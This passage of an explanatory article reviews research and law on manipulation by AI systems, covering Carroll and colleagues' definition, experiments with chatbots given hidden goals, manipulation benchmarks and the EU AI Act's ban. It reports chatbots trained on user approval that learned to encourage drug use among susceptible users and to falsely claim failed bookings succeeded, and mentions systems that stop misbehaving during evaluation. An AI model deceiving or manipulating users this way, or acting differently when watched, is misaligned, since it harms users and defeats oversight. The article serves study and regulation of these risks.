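Asking people afterwards is unreliable because the system has already changed them. Someone whom a recommender turned into a fanatic would probably rate it well. Asking beforehand avoids this problem but relies on people who don't yet know what they would learn. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers dispute whether the judgments of a person's earlier and later selves can be compared. They also see two practical limits. Platforms that earn money from people's time have a reason to ignore users who want to spend less time on them, and it may be unethical to respect some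 meta-preferences, such as, presumably, a wish to become more hateful.

### Training a chatbot on its users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran one of the first direct tests of whether chatbots trained on human approval learn to manipulate the people who give it. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained language model, talk to simulated users who gave its responses a thumbs up or thumbs down. They then trained it towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

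The conversations covered four situations: therapy-like talks, help with bookings, advice on whether to try something harmful, and political questions. Other language models played the users and rewarded bad behaviour. In the therapy setting, they responded well to support for their plans to take drugs or steal, and in the booking setting, they responded badly to news that a booking had failed. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to encourage the drug use and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. The users did not see the error messages, so they could not tell that these claims were false.

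Most real people would presumably not reward a therapist for encouraging their addiction, so the researchers reran the therapy setting with a mixture of users. Even when only 2 percent of them rewarded harmful responses, the chatbot learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while it treated everyone else normally. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) explained that the researchers had decided in advance which users were "gameable" and given them telltale traits, such as dependence on the therapist's advice. According to Williams and colleagues, the targeting still occurs if the descriptions don't call these users gullible.

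The obvious safeguards worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety training had little effect on the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75 percent of the data. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of booking. It told one user who wanted tickets for an international film festival that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no difference between the trained model and the original, including when only 2 percent of users were gameable.

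This experiment tests incentives most directly of the four axes, because the researchers controlled what the users rewarded and observed what the chatbot learned. The selective targeting is also some evidence of intent, since a system that misbehaves only with users who reward it is not doing so by accident. The model's written reasoning sometimes included plans to deceive users for their own supposed good, but Williams and colleagues caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answers. The researchers judged harm themselves, and their judgment is hard to dispute in cases such as a chatbot recommending methamphetamine. The study could not measure covertness in people.

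It also leaves open how many real users would reward harmful responses. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority is enough, which is fair for the therapy setting. The advice setting is less convincing because users who took the harmful action then had a good experience and gave higher ratings, a set-up that Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. They cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. The worry about long horizons remains largely untested. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the harm did not increase significantly.

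### Do manipulative tactics change people's minds?

In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues ran a lab study with 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. They then discussed the question with OpenAI's GPT-4o for five to ten turns and rated the statement again. In four of the six conditions, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative tactics. The goal was either harmful, such as promoting risky investments, or beneficial. In the other two conditions, the model had no hidden goal and no instructions to manipulate. The researchers also varied whether the model received the participant's profile.

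Participants whose chatbot had a harmful goal had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief. This comparison between conditions is better evidence of steering than the average change in ratings, which was 15.7 points. The average is weak evidence of manipulation because it ignores the direction of the change, covers all six conditions, and includes changes that occur simply because people rarely put a slider in exactly the same place twice. With direction included, the median change was close to zero.

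Shen and colleagues also applied four existing methods of detecting manipulation or judging persuasion to the conversations. An overall rating of persuasiveness had a correlation of only 0.14 with how far people's beliefs moved, and the other scores had almost none. The study measures belief change, which is one ingredient of harm, but not intent, because the researchers wrote the model's goals into its instructions.

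This result is a problem for benchmarks that score only tactics. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,000 scenarios, with GPT-4o playing the user in four-turn conversations. Another GPT-4o model rated each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 strategies, including flattery, false urgency and emotional blackmail. Four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, averaged more than 30 out of 150. These four also rank high in general ability, but the similarly capable GPT-5.4 scored much lower, so ability alone does not explain the scores.

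In *CogManip*, the user resisted much less when manipulation scores were higher (a correlation of −0.89), whereas the correlations in real people were near zero. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Yue and colleagues first averaged their results into 65 points, one for each model in each type of scenario, which removes most of the variation between conversations. Their "user" was itself a language model, which may respond to manipulative wording much more predictably than people do.

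The benchmark mainly measures tactics. It also gives some evidence of intent, because the judge reads the tested model's reasoning, which the user doesn't see, though here too that reasoning may not reflect what actually produced the model's behavior. It cannot measure covertness, because no person takes part.

In *CogManip*, Yue and colleagues define manipulation as strategic, covert influence that interferes with or bypasses rational deliberation, and they credit the definition to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. Neither version of that paper proposes such a definition, though the published version discusses bypassed deliberation as part of the definition by Kenton and colleagues. Yue and colleagues also credit the 2023 paper with proposing to use simulated user feedback, but they seem to have confused it with the 2024 experiment by Williams and colleagues.

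The strongest evaluation by a developer is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), which tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, then either talked to the model or read a set of information cards. They then gave their view again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus payment. The model always had a covert goal. Depending on the condition, it also had instructions either to use manipulative tactics or not to deceive anyone.

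An AI judge looked for eight tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in the conversations about public policy. It found them in 30.3 percent of responses when the model had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8 percent when it did not. But the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's views on policy, and both changed them more often than the cards did. In finance, the model was better at strengthening views that people already leaned towards when it had instructions to manipulate. Results from India differed significantly from the British and American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons.

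The health results show why the choice of baseline matters. There, the version without instructions to manipulate strengthened people's existing views less often than the cards did, but the cards were one-sided too. The comparison therefore shows only that the model was less persuasive than another attempt at persuasion, not how either compares with leaving people alone.

Akbulut and colleagues treat the tactics as a proxy for harm to people's autonomy, and changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for harmful outcomes. Both proxies therefore concern the harm axis, though nobody established that any participant ended up worse off. The researchers call the second proxy "persuasive efficacy" because they cannot tell whether a manipulative tactic or an ordinary argument changed someone's mind. A sample of ten thousand doesn't solve this problem, which is the last challenge in the published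 paper's table.

A good result on one task may not carry over to another. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports that models rank differently in manipulativeness from task to task, and that the most extreme rates of manipulation appear only when the prompt explicitly permits it.

### Making the influence visible

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, come closest to testing covertness, because they varied how much people knew about the influence. They had 488 Americans seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. After the third reply, about half saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, tags marked the replies that used a manipulative tactic, and these participants could open an explanation of the tactic and the goal behind it.

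Participants moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale without these disclosures and 3.3 points with them, a 78 percent reduction. The 15.3-point figure may be inflated, because participants chose from topics on which their initial ratings were among the lowest, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer again. The 12-point difference between the groups is more reliable, since both chose their topics in the same way.

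This is good evidence that hidden influence becomes much weaker when someone exposes it, but it is less clear which part of the exposure weakened it. For Carroll and colleagues, covertness depends on whether people know the specific method. But the participants also got a general warning, and their trust in the chatbot's good intentions fell from 5.0 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale, so they may simply have stopped listening to it. Testing this would require one group that got only the general warning and another that got the same interface with an honest chatbot.

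The tags were also more accurate than any real product could currently make them, because the chatbot planned its tactic before writing each reply and the interface took the tags from that plan. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them.

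## How does the law treat unintended manipulation, and how was the paper received?

When a chatbot manipulates people, courts often have to decide whether anyone meant it to, though researchers can leave that question open. Carroll and colleagues reviewed existing law and found no single body of rules against manipulation. Criminal law covers some related wrongs, such as deception and coercion, while other rules belong to contract, tort, consumer, competition, employment or financial law. They cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who thinks this fragmentation makes it hard to build a consistent legal account of manipulation.

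### Rules written for human manipulators

Most American rules on deceptive trade practices do not require proof of intent. But Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who argues that courts still treat proof of intent as key evidence, and there is little precedent on what intent would mean for an algorithm. Suppose a lender's advertising system learns by trial and error to offer a particular customer expensive loans late at night, when she is tired and accepts them. Nobody at the company chose this tactic or knows about it, so the company's emails and meeting notes contain no evidence of intent.

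Another common legal test, based on how a reasonable person would have reacted, is also hard to apply to this advert. The system chose to show it to one customer at one moment, so a judge who looks at it at noon may find it harmless. The company may also produce so many versions of its adverts that it cannot monitor them all or recover the one she saw. Willis considers the manipulation of consumers inevitable once companies use AI to maximise profit, and she expects enforcement to be very difficult unless the law and its standards of evidence change.

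Financial regulators have faced the problem for longer, because algorithms already do most of the trading on almost all electronic markets. Regulators generally understand market manipulation as behaviour that gives a false impression of supply and demand, and therefore of price. According to Carroll and colleagues, the United States requires proof of intent but the United Kingdom does not. A trading algorithm that learns on its own to mislead other traders could therefore break the British rule but not the American one. They also cite another scholar's warning that removing intent from such rules is not straightforward, particularly in criminal law.

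In the published paper, Carroll and colleagues recommend making AI systems easier to audit, improving users' understanding of them, and addressing the "perverse incentives" to build manipulative ones, but they don't draft a law. These incentives are mostly commercial and act on companies, unlike the training incentives in the paper's first axis. They also argue that society should take precautions without waiting for certainty about how to define or measure manipulation. The proposals are modest and don't specify who would do the auditing or how burdensome a precaution may be, but a government could adopt all of them without first settling what manipulation is.

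### The European Union's ban

The EU's AI Act addresses unintended manipulation more directly. Article 5(1)(a) has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that violate it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban has four conditions, all of which must hold:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
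- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the objective *or the effect* of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise would not have.
- This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission reads these conditions, but they do not bind the courts. The Commission approved a draft in February 2025 and, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), enacted the guidelines that July.

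Paragraph 69 of the February text applies the ban to systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". The European Commission gives two examples: a system may learn manipulative techniques because its training data contain many instances of them, or because the techniques "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback. Carroll and colleagues describe the same two routes, and the footnote to the first example cites their paper. The footnote to the second cites three other works on how AI systems exploit flaws in their objectives, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The Commission used the paper only to explain how a system could learn to manipulate, and did not adopt its definition of manipulation.

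The word "purposefully" seems to conflict with a ban on unintended manipulation. The European Commission resolves this by treating purpose as a property of the technique or the system. A technique qualifies if it is designed to undermine people's free choice or "objectively" aims to, and a system may pursue implicit objectives that nobody programmed. This resembles the preprint's as-if definition and has a similar weakness, since an authority would still have to determine which objective a system is pursuing. The words "or the effect" help only partly because they are in the third condition. Under the second, the authority must still show that the technique was purposefully manipulative, unless it was subliminal or deceptive.

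The European Commission also excludes manipulation that is "merely incidental", if the provider has taken appropriate precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. This would probably protect a careful company whose recommender, while exploring at random, shows someone a harmful video, which is the case Carroll and colleagues raise against definitions without intent. The exclusion is a sensible way to assign legal responsibility but an odd way to classify a system's behaviour, because two systems could behave identically and only the one whose provider did less testing would count as purposefully manipulative.

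On the paper's four axes, the ban and the preprint's definition differ most over covertness and harm.

| Axis | Preprint's definition | Article 5(1)(a), as the Commission reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | The system acts as if pursuing one | Not required |
| Intent | The system acts as if it had it | No human intent required, but manipulative techniques must be "purposeful" |
| Covertness | Required | Required only for subliminal techniques |
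| Harm | Not required | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |

The European Commission says the ban also covers people who know about an attempt to influence them but cannot control or resist it. A chatbot that openly nags a lonely user until he hands over his savings could therefore violate the Act, although it would not count as manipulation under the preprint's definition. A news feed that secretly shifts its readers' politics would meet that definition, but the Act probably permits it unless someone can show significant physical, psychological or financial harm.

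Whether harm counts as significant depends on the case. The European Commission considers how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts or accumulates. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally fall below the threshold. Ten minutes of annoyed scrolling per user, caused by a recommender, would probably fall below it too, but the harm from a recommender that fosters compulsive use might not, because the Commission mentions addictive design as a possible source of depression and insomnia.

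The guidelines partly address Willis's problem with personalised advertising. Authorities normally ask whether a technique would impair the decisions of an average member of the group it affects. When that test doesn't work, for instance because the manipulation is highly tailored, the European Commission lets them consider specific individuals instead. This matters for systems like the therapy chatbot in the 2024 experiment by Williams and colleagues, which encouraged drug use only in the small minority of users who rewarded it, so an average user would have noticed nothing wrong.

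An authority must still show that people decided something they would not otherwise have decided, which again requires a baseline. The European Commission lowers this burden by accepting evidence that a system is likely to have such an effect, even if it hasn't yet. The Commission also excludes harms caused by outside factors that the provider could not reasonably foresee, such as events in a user's private life. Companies will probably invoke this exclusion often, since people harmed by a chatbot frequently had other troubles as well.

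### From the preprint to legal advice

In August 2023, before the Act took its final form, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman's *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) responded to the European Parliament's amendments, which used the phrase "purposefully manipulative" without defining it. They proposed using the preprint's three criteria to identify such techniques. A regulator would look for a system that gains reward by aiming at an outcome through a particular action, while the people affected have little awareness of how it is trying to change them.

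Franklin and colleagues also doubted one of these criteria, covertness, because people can recognise some manipulation, such as guilt trips. They concluded that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation but sometimes misleads. The law ended up reflecting this doubt more than their proposal. Two months after their paper, Carroll and colleagues published a version of their own that no longer contained the definition Franklin and colleagues had relied on.

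Their other main proposal was to protect people's preferences as well as their behaviour. A system might change what someone wants now but affect her behaviour only much later, when few people would connect the two. The final Article 5(1)(a) still refers only to behaviour, although the European Commission's explanation of what impairs a decision includes effects on how people form opinions and beliefs.

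The guidelines resemble the paper by Franklin and colleagues in other places. Both describe, in nearly the same words and with the same reference, systems that stop misbehaving during an evaluation and resume afterwards. Both also state that people can make an informed decision only if they understand how the AI system may be influencing them. The European Commission does not cite Franklin and colleagues in either place, and a common source could explain the overlap.

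In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) says that manipulation involves an intention to change a decision, an incentive to do so, and plausible deniability. He credits the first two to Franklin and colleagues, who had taken them from the preprint. Since courts are reluctant to treat AI systems as agents, he suggests that they could look for the intention in the designers' aims, the product's stated purpose, the user's aims, and the foreseeable effects.

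The companion chatbot Replika illustrates the first two. Its makers promise in the app-store description that users can form "an actual emotional connection", so Krook infers that they directly intend such attachments. He adds that they may indirectly intend to hold users' attention for long periods. He draws on Ashton's work on oblique intent but applies it more loosely, to consequences that designers know are likely rather than almost certain.

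Even this broader notion of intent has limits. Krook discusses a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of intense conversations with a chatbot, which his widow blames for his death. The company presumably wanted an engaging product, and a user's death doesn't serve that goal. Foreseeability is a more promising basis for responsibility, because companies can hardly claim they couldn't foresee such harms now that the case is public. Causation would still be hard to prove, since the man was already in despair.

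Krook concludes that the AI Act treats intention as reasonable foreseeability, but he relies partly on an explanatory passage from Parliament's 2023 draft. The European Commission takes the simpler view that the provider need not have intended anything. Foreseeability matters later, when an authority asks whether significant harm was reasonably likely and whether the provider took precautions against it.

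He also doubts that telling people they are talking to an AI system will protect them, since users can become attached to a chatbot they know is a machine. This is a fair warning about the paper's proposal to improve users' understanding, but whether it applies depends on what users are told. Users can't learn from the label "this is an AI" the specific way the system is trying to change them. In 2026, Smith and colleagues tested disclosures that included this information, and participants who saw them moved much less towards the chatbot's hidden goal.

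In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. They describe their interest as "ultimately more behavioral than philosophical", and look for patterns of behaviour that would count as deceptive in a human. Their aim, like the preprint's, is to identify the behaviour without first deciding whether a machine has a mind. They go further on policy, proposing mandatory risk assessments for systems capable of deception and laws requiring companies to disclose when people are dealing with a bot. The European Commission cites them where it extends the ban to systems that learn to deceive because deception improves their performance.

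### Tarsney's rival definition

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, criticises the preprint on two points. He argues that "as if" intent has most of the same difficulties as real intent, because a system may consistently push people in one direction even if its behaviour as a whole doesn't fit any coherent set of incentives. He also thinks manipulation need not be covert, since advertisements and political messages can manipulate people who know what is going on. Carroll and colleagues had already dropped the "as if" definition when he wrote this, but his second objection still applies because the published paper calls covertness a likely prerequisite for manipulation.

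Tarsney's alternative looks only at the system's effects. A statement is manipulative if it tends to move someone's choice further from the one she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which she has seen all the relevant public information and had enough time to think. He does not assume that she reasons well or draws the right conclusions. He keeps the conditions modest so that researchers could roughly recreate them and observe what people endorse, without having to judge what is rational or good.

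This definition handles several cases that are difficult for the four axes. A language model that has merely copied a manipulator's tactics counts as manipulative if its statements have the wrong effect, and so does a chatbot that applies pressure openly. The mathematics tutor does not count, even if the student doesn't know how it orders her exercises, because on reflection she would endorse the studying it gets her to do. The test is the person's own informed judgment, so nobody has to decide whether a change is harmful by some outside standard. If the aim is to protect people from bad influence, whatever its source, this definition is better than the preprint's.

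It is less clear what "further from" means. Tarsney explains it most fully for his parallel definition of deception. Suppose a woman thinks a food supplement has a 30 percent chance of working, and would put it at 60 percent under semi-ideal conditions. A sales pitch that lowers her estimate to 20 percent is deceptive. So is one that raises it to 95 percent, because she is now 35 points from the informed estimate instead of 30. But a pitch that exaggerates the evidence and leaves her at 80 percent does not count as deceptive under this definition, because she is only 20 points away.

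For choices, Tarsney suggests comparing what the person chose with what they would have chosen if the system had said nothing. Under this test, a chatbot is not manipulative if it talks someone out of a terrible phone contract and into a poor one while hiding a good one. The test also permits manipulation for a person's own good. If a smoker would endorse quitting, a chatbot may shame her into it, because only the result matters. Many people would still call that manipulation, and an account based on how the influence works can explain why.

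Tarsney concedes that his standard is hard to apply. Testing one model would mean comparing people's initial choices, their choices after using the model, and the choices they endorse after proper reflection, across many people and topics. He estimates that this would take thousands of hours of work per model, which he calls unrealistic at scale. He therefore proposes "defensive" AI systems that add missing context to misleading statements, along with rules requiring disclosure of the model, prompt, and edits used to produce AI-generated content.

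Defenders of the paper can reasonably reply that Tarsney's test identifies manipulation only after a system has influenced someone, at least in a trial. Incentives can be examined earlier. Engineers who know they are rewarding a chatbot for its users' approval can expect some manipulation before anyone has used it. Tarsney himself accepts that a system that intends to deceive may do so in a wider range of circumstances than one that does not.

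Tarsney's test also shares a weakness with asking users whether they approve of how they have changed, because the system may already have altered the judgment that both rely on. If a year of recommendations has made a user devoted to a political cause, she may give the cause her savings and endorse the gift after any amount of reflection. The post that prompted the donation would then not be manipulative by Tarsney's test, and the earlier posts might not be either, since perhaps none of them led her to a choice she would have rejected at the time. Judging the donation by her earlier values instead would bring back the baseline problem that Carroll and colleagues could not solve either.
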